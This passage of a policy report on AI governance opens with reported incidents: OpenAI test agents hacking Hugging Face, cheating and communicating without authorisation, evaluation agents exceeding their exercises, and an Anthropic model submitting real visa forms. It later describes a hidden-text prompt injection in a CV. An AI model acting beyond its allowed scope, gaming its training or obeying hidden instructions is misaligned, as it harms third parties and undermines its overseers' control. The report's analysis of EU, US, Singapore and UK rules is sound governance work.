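All of these deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident. A developer that monitors its tests badly may discover a problem weeks late and still report it on time. So a duty to monitor internal tests would probably have helped Hugging Face more than a shorter deadline.

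Federal hacking law fits the case badly. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes a person who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization", and OpenAI says it neither instructed nor foresaw the break-in. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, but a court cannot convict an AI agent, and its reasoning does not show what anyone at OpenAI intended. The ignored warnings could support a negligence claim against OpenAI. In June 2026 President Trump ordered prosecutors to prioritise AI-assisted crimes under this Act and two other statutes, according to the Congressional Research Service. The order will affect people who deliberately use agents to commit such crimes more than developers that lose control of their agents.

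### OpenAI's response and further incidents

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype on 25 July. It also paused part of the training of its latest commercial models, for two weeks according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August. OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in an evaluation or reinforcement learning. If staff receive one of the most severe alerts and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under that rule, the burden of proof on 27 June would have been on those who wanted the test to continue.

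No regulator ordered any of this, and OpenAI could relax the rules when competition intensifies. But if OpenAI wrote them into its published safety framework, SB 53 would require it to follow them or publish a change.

OpenAI also asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine the models' behaviour. OpenAI limited their 91-page analysis to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The warning signs of May and June fell outside that period, so the public knows about them mainly from OpenAI. An EU serious-incident report would have had a wider scope, because it must describe the chain of events that led to the harm and analyse the root cause, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

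Other tests went wrong that summer. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) disclosed two incidents at outside organisations that were evaluating its models. The UK's AI Security Institute had given agents internet access for a simulated attack and found 19 cases in which they went beyond the exercise. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another company's models. The institute noticed the activity three days after the evaluation began and contained it within about an hour. In the other incident, the testing company Irregular had connected its test environment to the internet by mistake. The fictional target had the same name as a real website, and the model broke into the real website.

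In both cases the evaluator controlled the test environment and could most easily have prevented the problem. Evaluators are not model developers, so a law that covers only developers' internal tests would not apply to them, even though many proposals would have them do far more testing.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an incident at Anthropic. One of the company's models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August, and the department processed none of them. Anthropic told the department on 8 October, about five months after the first application. Few people would call the harm serious, but the failure resembles OpenAI's because a model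 that could not complete a test as intended continued the task on a real system.

### The White House instruction to report

The day after Anthropic's report, the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, told all AI companies to disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported the instruction. The task force called reporting a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but it named no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

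The task force's leaders warned companies that "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" would not be tolerated. Yet *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that their first official meeting, on 15 October, did not discuss new laws or rules. The meeting began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for the task force to decide how the government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, was also put in charge of designing the reporting system at the meeting. On 16 October, three federal agencies published voluntary advice on preparing for incidents during training.

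The instruction is broader than SB 53 but weaker. It sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage, so it would cover the visa applications, which California's law would not. But California can sue a large developer that fails to report, while the task force has not yet cited a statute that would let it do the same. Companies that depend on government contracts or goodwill may comply anyway.

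A company may also hesitate to report an incident if the report could be used against it. In November the task force urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Officials would probably then hear about more incidents. But a careless company could escape a penalty by reporting the incident it caused, unless the protection covers only the act of reporting and the company can still be punished for its carelessness.

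### Proposals to act before release

The first proposal in Congress came two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which cites the incident and would require large developers to be technically able to throttle their systems, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. That ability would have addressed part of the problem, because OpenAI needed until 23 July to shut down the known uses of the prototype's model family and found one more version running on 29 July. But it would not have changed the decision OpenAI's staff made on 27 June, when they could have stopped the test and chose not to.

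Other proposals would give outsiders more information. In October the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would have developers publish regular reports on their overall risks and hire independent evaluators. Regular reports suit internal models better than a report at release, because they are due even if the company releases nothing.

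Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed the most far-reaching plan. In June 2026 he called for mandatory tests for several dangers, including loss of control, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) expanded this into an outline for a federal law. Companies would have to assess their models' risks and submit to outside tests and audits. Evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, to stop AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can check them. Amodei opposes a general pause, arguing that it is infeasible and would let authoritarian states build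 powerful AI first.

In the Hugging Face incident, an evaluator inside OpenAI might have seen the warning signs in May and connected them with the alert in June, but would also have needed a way to take concerns to someone outside the team running the tests. The power to block training could have mattered too, because OpenAI later found that cheating and unauthorised communication had increased during training that contributed to the prototype. However, a regulator could have acted only if someone had measured the increase at the time. The waiting period addresses a different danger and would probably have made no difference, because the harm came from testing the prototype, not from using it to build another model. It would also need a workable definition of "much stronger", which may be as hard to write as SB 53's compute threshold.

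Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", the term for an industry shaping regulation to serve itself. Anthropic could afford resident evaluators and audits more easily than a start-up could. It has already begun working with embedded evaluators voluntarily, and a law modelled on its existing practices would cost it less than it would cost its rivals. But the wait and the power to block training would most burden the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Exempting small developers, as SB 53 does for its heavier duties, would address much of the concern about start-ups.

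Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised a related objection to Amodei's earlier essay. Karpf wants regulation but doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The Hugging Face incident gives some support to both critics. OpenAI had the monitoring tools and staff to stop its agents, but it decided for itself where to use the tools and which warnings were serious enough to act on.

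## The EU AI Act applied to a hiring agent

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers more stages of an AI agent's development and use than the American state laws do. It has rules for the company that trains a model, the company that builds a product on it and the business that uses the product, and it gives some rights to the people affected. Whether a product faces the Act's strictest requirements depends on its purpose. The Act lists choosing among job applicants as a high-risk use, so most of its rules apply to a hiring agent.

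Suppose company A trains a general-purpose model. Company B rents the model and builds a recruitment agent that reads applications, ranks the candidates and emails them. Employer C, a private company in the EU, uses the agent to fill a post, and D applies. D's CV mentions that she captained a women's chess team, and the agent ranks her lower because of it. Amazon abandoned a recruitment tool after discovering that it marked down CVs for similar reasons (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

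A is the model developer, B is the agent builder and C is the deployer. Under the Act, A and B are both "providers", A of a model and B of a system. D is an "affected person". She has none of the other roles because she neither built the agent nor gave it a task.

### Company A's duties for the model

Article 53 covers nearly all general-purpose models. A must keep technical documentation, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. It must also give builders such as B enough information for a "good understanding" of what the model can and cannot do. Gardhouse and colleagues consider this last duty too vague. A could tell B that the model performs well on a broad range of tasks and add a few general caveats, and B would have little power under the Act to demand more.

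Further duties apply if the model poses "systemic risk", meaning risk from the most advanced capabilities that could affect the whole EU market or society. Article 51 presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A may argue that its model doesn't pose this risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing it. Under Article 55, A must test a model with systemic risk, including by simulated attacks, reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

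A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among its 24 signatories, while Meta refused to sign. Under the code, developers should test models with the tools and scaffolding an agent would use, so the tests are more relevant to B's product than tests of a chatbot would be.

Little of this would help D. The code requires every signatory with such a model to assess four risks, which are loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A would have to assess discrimination only if it met the definition of systemic risk. That definition covers risks specific to the most capable models, and discrimination may not qualify because weaker models can be biased too. So A has no clear duty to check how its model ranks women's CVs, even though a correction by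 A would reach every recruitment product built on the model.

### Company B's duties for the agent

The amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), treats a system as high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment. Article 6 exempts systems that don't materially influence a decision, for example those that only perform a narrow procedural task. A tool that converted every CV to the same format might qualify. The exemption never covers profiling, which is the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics, such as their likely performance at work. B's agent profiles candidates, so it is not exempt.

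B cannot avoid the high-risk classification just by leaving the final decision to a human recruiter. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat a system as high-risk if its output heavily influences which candidates advance, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* also points out that human involvement alone does not change the classification.

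An agent sold for general office work is harder to classify. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), such an agent counts as high-risk if its documents and advertising present it as broadly useful and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Forbidding its use for hiring in the terms of service does not avoid this classification if the company's advertisements show the agent sorting applicants. The high-risk category could therefore include many general assistants whose makers never thought of them as recruitment software. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

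Once the agent is high-risk, B must meet these requirements:

- Risk management (Article 9): B identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduces them and repeats the process throughout the agent's life. It tests the agent before release against measures and thresholds chosen in advance.
- Data (Article 10): B examines its training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and takes steps to correct them.
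- Logs (Articles 12 and 19): the agent records events automatically, and B keeps the logs under its control for at least six months.
- Instructions (Article 13): B tells C what the agent is for, how accurate it is, what could go wrong and how people should oversee it.
- Human oversight (Article 14): B designs the agent so that C's staff can understand its output, override it and stop it.
- Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15): the agent performs consistently and resists errors and attacks.

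B must also write technical documentation, run a quality management system, register the agent in an EU database and attach the CE mark, the label on toys and appliances that shows they meet EU rules. For a recruitment system, B assesses its own compliance and signs a declaration, so it doesn't need a regulator's approval.

B is probably the least-cost avoider of D's problem. It could submit the same CV twice, once with "women's chess team" and once with "chess team", and compare the rankings. Running thousands of such pairs would cost little, and every employer that used the agent would benefit. C could run the same test, but then each of B's customers would have to repeat it.

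To find and correct some biases, B may need real data about people's ethnicity, religion or health, which EU privacy law normally restricts. Article 4a allows B to use such data for this purpose if no other data would work, but requires B to delete it once the bias is corrected. Gardhouse and colleagues object that this suits a system that a company tests once, whereas an agent needs repeated checks as its tasks and behaviour change. Invented CVs would solve part of the problem, since B could keep them and repeat the test after every update.

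### Company C's duties and D's rights

Article 26 contains most of C's duties. C must use the agent according to B's instructions and assign people with the right training and authority to oversee it. C must also monitor the agent, keep the logs under C's control for at least six months, and make sure that any data C supplies are relevant and representative. If C has reason to think the agent endangers people's health, safety or rights, C must stop using it and inform B and the authorities.

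Gardhouse and colleagues argue that these duties are too light for C, the company closest to the agent's actions. In their reading, B must design oversight measures but C need not carry them out. The text seems stricter. Article 13 requires B's instructions to include the oversight measures, and Article 26 requires C to follow the instructions. If B's instructions call for a person to review every rejection, C breaks the law by skipping the reviews. But their criticism holds if B writes vague instructions, because C's duties are then vague too.

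Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it. The duty applies mainly to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that assess creditworthiness or price certain insurance. A city council that used B's agent to hire a clerk would have to consider which groups the agent might harm, but C, an ordinary private employer, would not, even though D has the same interest in fair treatment in both cases.

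D has three rights under the Act. C must tell her that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about applicants. If the decision significantly affects her and she believes it has harmed her rights, Article 86 entitles her to an explanation of the agent's role and the main reasons for the decision. Under Article 85, she can also complain to the national market surveillance authority, the body that supervises product safety.

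The explanation may not tell D much. C can only pass on what the agent recorded, and if the log contains a score of 54 out of 100 with no reasons, C may not know that the chess team mattered. Even a written reason from the model may not be the true one. D also sees only her own application, while C can see that the agent has ranked women lower in several rounds of hiring. D's complaint is therefore most useful as a prompt for the authority, which can demand B's documents and data.

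The Act doesn't let D sue B or C for breaking it. She would have to rely on other laws, mainly those against discrimination. The EU's product liability directive wouldn't help her, because it covers harm such as injury and property damage but not a lost job.

### Dates after the 2026 amendments

The high-risk duties were due to apply to hiring systems from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. Technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The transparency duties in Article 50 still began on 2 August 2026, according to COBALT's *Digital omnibus on AI*.

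| Duty or right | Articles | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work | 5 | B and C | 2 February 2025 |
| Helping staff understand AI | 4 | B and C | 2 February 2025, reworded in July 2026 |
| Model documentation and information for builders | 53 | A | 2 August 2025 |
| Systemic-risk duties | 51, 52, 55 | A, normally above 10^25 operations | 2 August 2025 |
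| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 50 | B | 2 August 2026 |
| Complaint to an authority | 85 | D | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk requirements | 8–21, 43, 47–49 | B | 2 December 2027 |
| Written agreement on information and access | 25(4) | A and B | 2 December 2027 |
| Oversight, monitoring, logs and notice to applicants | 26 | C | 2 December 2027 |
| Explanation of a decision | 86 | D | In effect, 2 December 2027 |

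If A's model was already on the market on 2 August 2025, A has until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance. The Commission has been able to fine model developers since 2 August 2026. Detailed rules on how it gains access to models and conducts proceedings that can lead to fines took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

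If D applies in December 2026, the agent must make clear when it emails her that it is an AI system. It also must not judge her emotions from a video interview, because separate Commission guidelines from 2025 apply the workplace ban to recruitment. But the Act does not yet require B to test for bias or C to explain its decision. Other laws still protect her, including EU privacy law, which restricts decisions made without any human involvement.

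Some agents may stay outside the high-risk rules for longer. Article 111 exempts most systems on the market before a cut-off date, unless their design later changes significantly. The European Commission's draft gave the cut-off as 2 August 2026, the original start date. Agents may not stay exempt for long, because builders often replace the underlying model, and a new model could easily count as a significant design change.

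### When B fine-tunes the model

B might continue training A's model on records of past hiring decisions. B is already responsible for the agent, so its duties as a system provider stay the same, but it may also take on A's duties for the model.

Under a rule of thumb in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If A's model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, B's modification would have to use more than 10^25. That would take 10,000 advanced chips about a month, far more computing power than a recruitment start-up would use. Even then, B would be responsible only for its modification.

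Small modifications to a model can still create serious risks. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) warn that downstream developers, such as companies that fine-tune existing models, can add dangerous capabilities or weaken safety features, and so undermine rules for the original developers. But downstream developers are numerous and varied, so regulating them all directly would be difficult and could discourage innovation. The researchers expect the law will need to make original developers reduce the risks of later modification, for example by restricting what customers can change. They would regulate downstream developers directly only where those developers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

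A can follow this approach if B fine-tunes the model on A's servers, because A can screen the training data and test the result. A can't do either if B downloads an open-weight model. If B's fine-tuning then adds a dangerous capability, such as help with hacking, the compute rule could exempt B from a model developer's duties.

D is better protected in this respect. If C's past managers preferred men, fine-tuning on their decisions could teach the agent the same preference with very little computing power. B would have to look for that bias however little computing power it used, because its duties depend on the agent's purpose. The compute rule is a bigger problem for harms that are not tied to a use on the high-risk list.

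### When C changes the agent or its purpose

Article 25 makes C the provider of a high-risk system, with all of B's duties, if C puts its own name on the agent, makes a "substantial modification" to it, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. In the first case, a contract can leave the duties with B.

Changing an agent's purpose is the easiest way to become its provider by accident. Suppose C buys a general office agent whose maker has clearly and consistently ruled out hiring, and C uses it to rank applicants anyway. C then becomes the provider and has to do the risk assessment, documentation and testing itself. The maker normally has to give a new provider technical documents, information about known weaknesses and access for testing. But it does not have to give C this help if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the agent into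 a high-risk system.

If the maker instead advertised the agent for "any office task", the agent was probably high-risk from the start under the Commission's draft guidelines, so the maker has the provider's duties and C is only a deployer. Responsibility for the same use of the same software can therefore depend on how the maker advertised it. This gives makers a reason to be clear about what their agents are for, but it is hard on a small employer that never read the restrictions.

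Adding a tool to B's recruitment agent may count as a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change that B did not foresee or plan in its original assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Connecting the agent to C's calendar is unlikely to qualify, but connecting it to a service that searches applicants' social media probably would, because the agent would then assess them using information that B never tested for bias. If B had planned for such searches and tested them, B would remain the provider.

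B can therefore influence who is responsible. If it approves only five tools, a customer that adds a sixth may become the provider. B could approve hundreds to make the agent more attractive, but it would then have to assess them all. If C becomes the provider by substantially modifying the agent, B must still cooperate, because it sold the agent for a high-risk use and cannot plausibly claim to have ruled that use out.

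### How well the Act fits agents

Gardhouse and colleagues examined how the Act responds to five problems with agents. These are unreliable performance, misuse, privacy, unequal treatment and human oversight. They conclude that the Act addresses many of these problems, but with rules designed for systems that stay the same after release. An agent's behaviour also depends on the tools, permissions and surroundings it has later.

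The accuracy requirement works for a system that labels photographs, because someone can check the labels. There is no agreed correct ranking of 200 job applicants, so B can report an accuracy figure that is weak evidence of whether the agent chooses well. The robustness requirement is more useful, in their view, but the Act mainly covers technical faults and backup systems and has little on agents that pursue their goals in unintended ways.

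They also find that safeguards against misuse work best on a single harmful request. Agents face subtler attacks, such as instructions hidden in a web page that the agent reads. An applicant could attack B's agent in this way by hiding white text in her CV that tells the agent to rank her first. The Act addresses this attack better than their general verdict suggests, because Article 15 requires protection, where appropriate, against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The doctored CV fits that description well.

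Their doubts about oversight also apply less to hiring than to some other uses. They point out that a stop button is of little use after an agent has done something irreversible, and that people may not be able to follow an agent's actions in real time. But a recruiter has days to review a ranking, and C can reconsider a rejected applicant until it fills the post.

They find that the Act divides enforcement in a complicated way. The Commission's AI Office supervises A's model, while national authorities supervise B's agent and C's use of it. If A built a recruitment agent on its own model, the AI Office would supervise both, so A and B could sell competing products under different regulators. If D's complaint leads back from C's settings to B's agent and then to A's model, at least two authorities have to share information. Fines for most violations can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide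 turnover, much more than in California.

The regulators may lack the staff to use these powers. The AI Office had about 125 employees in late 2025, against a target of 140, and their work covered much more than enforcement. The experts who led the drafting of the code of practice wanted 200 people to work on the Act, including 100 in the AI safety unit. Gardhouse and colleagues estimate that senior technical staff at the AI Office earn $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute and $200,000 to $340,000 at METR. They also found no clear plan for giving the AI Office the computing power it needs to test advanced models.

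This shortage matters more for A's duties than for D's complaint. Testing whether a frontier model could escape its developer's control takes rare skills, while checking whether B compared men's and women's CVs, or whether C kept its logs, is closer to an ordinary audit. The national authorities will do those checks, and many were still deciding on their structure and size when the three researchers were writing. A German draft law proposed 100 full-time posts.

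### Who is the provider of a chain of systems?

Suppose C connects B's agent to two others. Company E's agent summarises what applicants have published online, and company F's agent scores their writing. B's agent ranks applicants using the summary, the score and the CV. E's agent tends to leave out work experience when someone has posted a lot about hobbies, which doesn't bother E's usual customers. B's agent treats the missing experience as a sign that D's CV is exaggerated and ranks D last. The harm comes from combining the agents, each of which works as its maker described.

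One can argue that nobody counts as this chain's provider under the Act, because B, E and F each built, assessed and sold only one part of it. E may have no high-risk duties at all, because it sells a general summariser. C must follow three sets of instructions, none of which covers the combination. Gardhouse and colleagues add that makers of the tools that agents use often count as neither model providers nor system providers, so the Act reaches them mainly through contracts. On this view, nobody has to test the chain, document it or design a way to oversee it.

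C is arguably the provider. Under Article 3, a provider is anyone who develops an AI system and sells it or "puts the AI system into service under its own name or trademark". Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use". An employer that assembles three agents into a hiring system for its own use fits this definition fairly well. Article 25 also makes C the provider, because C changed B's agent in a way B did not plan for and gave E's summariser a high-risk purpose.

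B must also assess the risks from foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines to cover interaction "with other systems, including other AI systems". Article 15 requires the agent to be as resilient as possible to errors from such interaction. If B lets customers connect other agents, it should expect some of those agents to supply incomplete summaries.

When C chose and connected the tools itself, the Act's text supports the reply better than the gap argument. This is not certain, because the Act does not define where one AI system ends and another begins, and C might say that it runs three systems under their makers' names. But C would then have to explain why linking them was not a substantial modification. If the reason is that B had planned for these connections, B remains the provider and should have assessed them.

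The gap argument is stronger when the agent finds its own tools. B's agent might find E's summariser in an online directory and start using it without C's knowledge. C has not modified anything, and B has never heard of E. But B designed an agent that can add tools, and could have limited it to an approved list. Article 9 covers risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, so B would probably have to address this one, although the Act contains no explicit requirement to do so.

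Even where the Act makes clear which company is the provider, that company may be unable to meet its obligations. As the provider, C would need technical information from B, E and F. Article 25(4) requires a provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and access that the provider needs, and the amended text lists AI models among the things supplied. The article exempts most free and open-source tools, but not general-purpose models. A small employer also has little chance of negotiating with a large software company. The AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes the role of a provider's suppliers as among the least settled parts of the Act.

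The Commission has published only limited guidance on agents. In an FAQ, it explains that an agent contains at least a general-purpose model and is an AI system, because "it will usually have some form of interface". This confirms that the Act covers agents but leaves unclear how to treat several of them working together. The draft guidelines of May 2026 also discuss complex and agentic systems, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, but they address which systems are high-risk, not who is responsible for them.

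The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, with examples of when a company becomes a provider. The guidelines could settle whether an employer that connects a new tool to the agent takes on a provider's duties, and who is responsible when the agent makes the connection itself.

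## Singapore's and Britain's guidance for businesses that deploy agents

A business that deploys an agent decides what the agent may do to its customers, though it often neither trained the model nor built the agent. Most of the EU's duties for deployers start only in December 2027, but Singapore and the United Kingdom already have guidance for deployers. Singapore wrote a detailed voluntary manual on how to run agents. British regulators mostly tell businesses that existing laws apply to agents too, and some of those laws carry very large fines.

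An online clothing shop might rent a customer-service agent and let it approve or refuse refunds. The shop accepts returns for 60 days, but an old page in its files still gives a limit of 28. The agent relies on the old page and refuses a customer who writes on day 40. If the agent handles 10,000 requests a month and refuses 2,000 of them, 200 wrongly, customers lose £8,000 a month at an average refund of £40. Many of them may never find out that the agent made a mistake.

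### Limits, responsibility and tests in Singapore's framework

Singapore's Minister for Digital Development and Information, Josephine Teo, launched the framework at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Her ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes it as the world's first comprehensive guide for businesses to deploying agents responsibly. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which wrote the framework, revised it in May after more than 60 companies had commented. Compliance is voluntary, but businesses remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out.

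IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes two properties of an agent. Its action-space is what it can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Its autonomy is its freedom to decide how to do it, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people supervise it. A refund agent that can read orders but cannot move money has a small action-space. One that can pay refunds but must follow a fixed procedure has a larger action-space but little autonomy.

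IMDA advises businesses to give an agent only the tools and data it needs, and to enforce the limits in software rather than in the agent's written instructions. An agent told not to refund more than £100 might still do so, for example because a customer's message tricks it, but a payment system that rejects refunds above £100 will block the payment. Each agent should also have its own identity, linked to a person or department, so that the business can trace its decisions. As a rule of thumb, nobody should be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

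How much freedom an agent should have depends partly on how bad a mistake would be and whether anyone could reverse it. The framework gives the example of Dayos, a software company that uses an agent for its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on severity, reversibility and how realistically a person could review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer regularly audits a sample. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the solution. The agent does not work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

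The clothing shop could sort its refund decisions in the same way, but it might protect only itself. IMDA suggests human approval for irreversible actions, such as payments, and for actions that may create liability. A shop worried mainly about its own money would have staff approve large refunds and let the agent refuse requests without approval, because refusing a refund moves no money. Staff would then see none of the 200 wrong refusals. IMDA also recommends blocking an agent's action when no human approver is available. Blocking a payment would leave the customer without a refund, so the shop would do better to hold the request and tell the customer when someone will review it.

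The framework also uses refunds as an example of conflict between agents. A customer-support agent may offer refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a second agent that protects revenue blocks refunds above a certain amount. Each could pass its own tests, so IMDA wants businesses to test agents together as well as separately. It also wants them to test every step of a task, and to repeat tests because an agent can respond differently to the same request.

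For the clothing shop, that would mean trying requests on days 27, 29, 59 and 61, many times and in different words. The request on day 29 would probably expose the old page. Cyber Sierra, a Singaporean company, had a similar problem with an agent that fills in security questionnaires, which made mistakes when its files contained several versions of a document, some of them expired. The company added information such as versions and expiry dates so that the agent would use only current documents. The shop could do the same, or delete the old page.

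IMDA divides responsibility within the business among four groups. Leaders decide what the business uses agents for; product teams build, test and monitor them; security teams protect them from attack; and the employees who work with them follow the rules and report problems. If the business rents an agent, it should settle in the contract who is responsible for matters such as security and performance, and ask for logs of what the agent does. If the supplier can't provide them, IMDA suggests looking for another product or giving the agent less sensitive work. A small shop may have one person in several of these roles and little influence over the supplier's contract.

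Customers should learn at the start of a conversation that they are dealing with an agent. They should also know what it can decide, how it uses their data and which person to contact if they are unhappy with a decision. IMDA adds that a business might ask users to double-check everything an agent tells them. But a customer often has nowhere to check except the shop's own website, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument that a customer should have double-checked.

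### Existing law in the United Kingdom

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces British consumer law, published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* on 9 March 2026. The guidance says that a business is responsible for an agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even if another company designed or supplies the agent.

The CMA says a business that uses an agent to process refunds, for example, should design and train it to respect customers' legal rights and the shop's own terms. Under British law, someone who buys clothes online can usually cancel within 14 days of delivery, and can normally reject faulty goods for a full refund within 30 days. The shop's 60-day policy adds to these rights. A person with appropriate experience should regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers. If the agent doesn't always take an extended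 returns policy into account, a fault much like the clothing shop's, the CMA says the business should quickly correct the agent's prompts and workflows.

The guidance is not legally binding but indicates what the CMA expects when it enforces the law, according to RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. Ashurst's *Free agent?* describes a 2024 act that allows the CMA to fine a business without going to court. The fine can be up to 10% of worldwide turnover, and the business may also have to compensate its customers. A shop with a turnover of £20 million could be fined up to £2 million, compared with £96,000 a year in wrongly refused refunds. However, the CMA is unlikely to target a small shop first, so the shop's customers may have to rely on the small claims court.

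Other regulators may also have an interest in the agent. The CMA works with three of them through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which published the discussion paper *The Future of Agentic AI* in March 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026), the paper gives the example of a retail assistant that could raise concerns for all four regulators at once.

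| Regulator | Area of law | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| CMA | Consumer protection | 10% of worldwide turnover |
| Information Commission's Office (ICO) | Data protection | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Ofcom | Online safety | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | Financial services | No fixed limit |

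Of these regulators, the CMA poses the greatest risk to the clothing shop. The ICO could act if the agent mishandled customers' personal data, and the FCA could act if the shop offered certain kinds of credit. Ofcom's online safety rules mainly cover search engines and services where users share content.

On 30 October 2026 the four regulators published the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal AI agents. These agents, such as Meta's Muse, act for a consumer, so the statement concerns Meta more directly than it does a shop whose agent answers customers. But the two kinds of agent will interact. If a shopper asks Muse to return a jacket, Muse may have to deal with the shop's refund agent, and Meta and the shop would each be responsible for their own agent.

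Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, had already said on 8 October that agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Neely, 2026, *AI agents*). He was speaking about the ICO's enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute after agents went beyond their tests.

In November the DRCF (2026) published a letter to ministers in which the four regulators set out what they expect of firms that launch personal agents. The regulators have complained that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open" (quoted in Loosemore, *Latest Agentic Score*, 2026). Existing law mostly lets regulators act only after a launch, so until then they depend on firms to approach them. The FCA has since published expectations for its own sector in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026).

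### The refund agent under both approaches

| Stage | Singapore's framework | CMA guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Assess the risks, limit the agent's tools in software, assign responsibility, test every step repeatedly, start with a small rollout | Train the agent on customers' rights and the shop's terms, test it, check what the supplier has done |
| While it runs | Log its actions, set alerts, check that human reviewers are effective, review it again when the model changes | Have an experienced person regularly review its exchanges with customers |
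| After complaints | Give customers a human contact, trace the fault through the logs, stop the agent if necessary | Correct the fault quickly, especially if it affects many people or vulnerable customers |
| If the shop ignores this | No penalty under the framework itself | A fine and possibly compensation, if the shop has broken the law |

IMDA's guidance gives the shop more help in finding the fault, but British law gives it a stronger reason to look for it. The two documents don't conflict, so a shop in either country could use both.

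Neither document explicitly tells the shop to review earlier refusals. If the shop corrects the agent after three months, it still owes 600 customers a total of £24,000 under its own terms, but customers who accepted the refusal won't claim the money. The shop could use the logs that IMDA recommends to find every refusal between day 29 and day 60 and pay those customers without waiting for them to complain.

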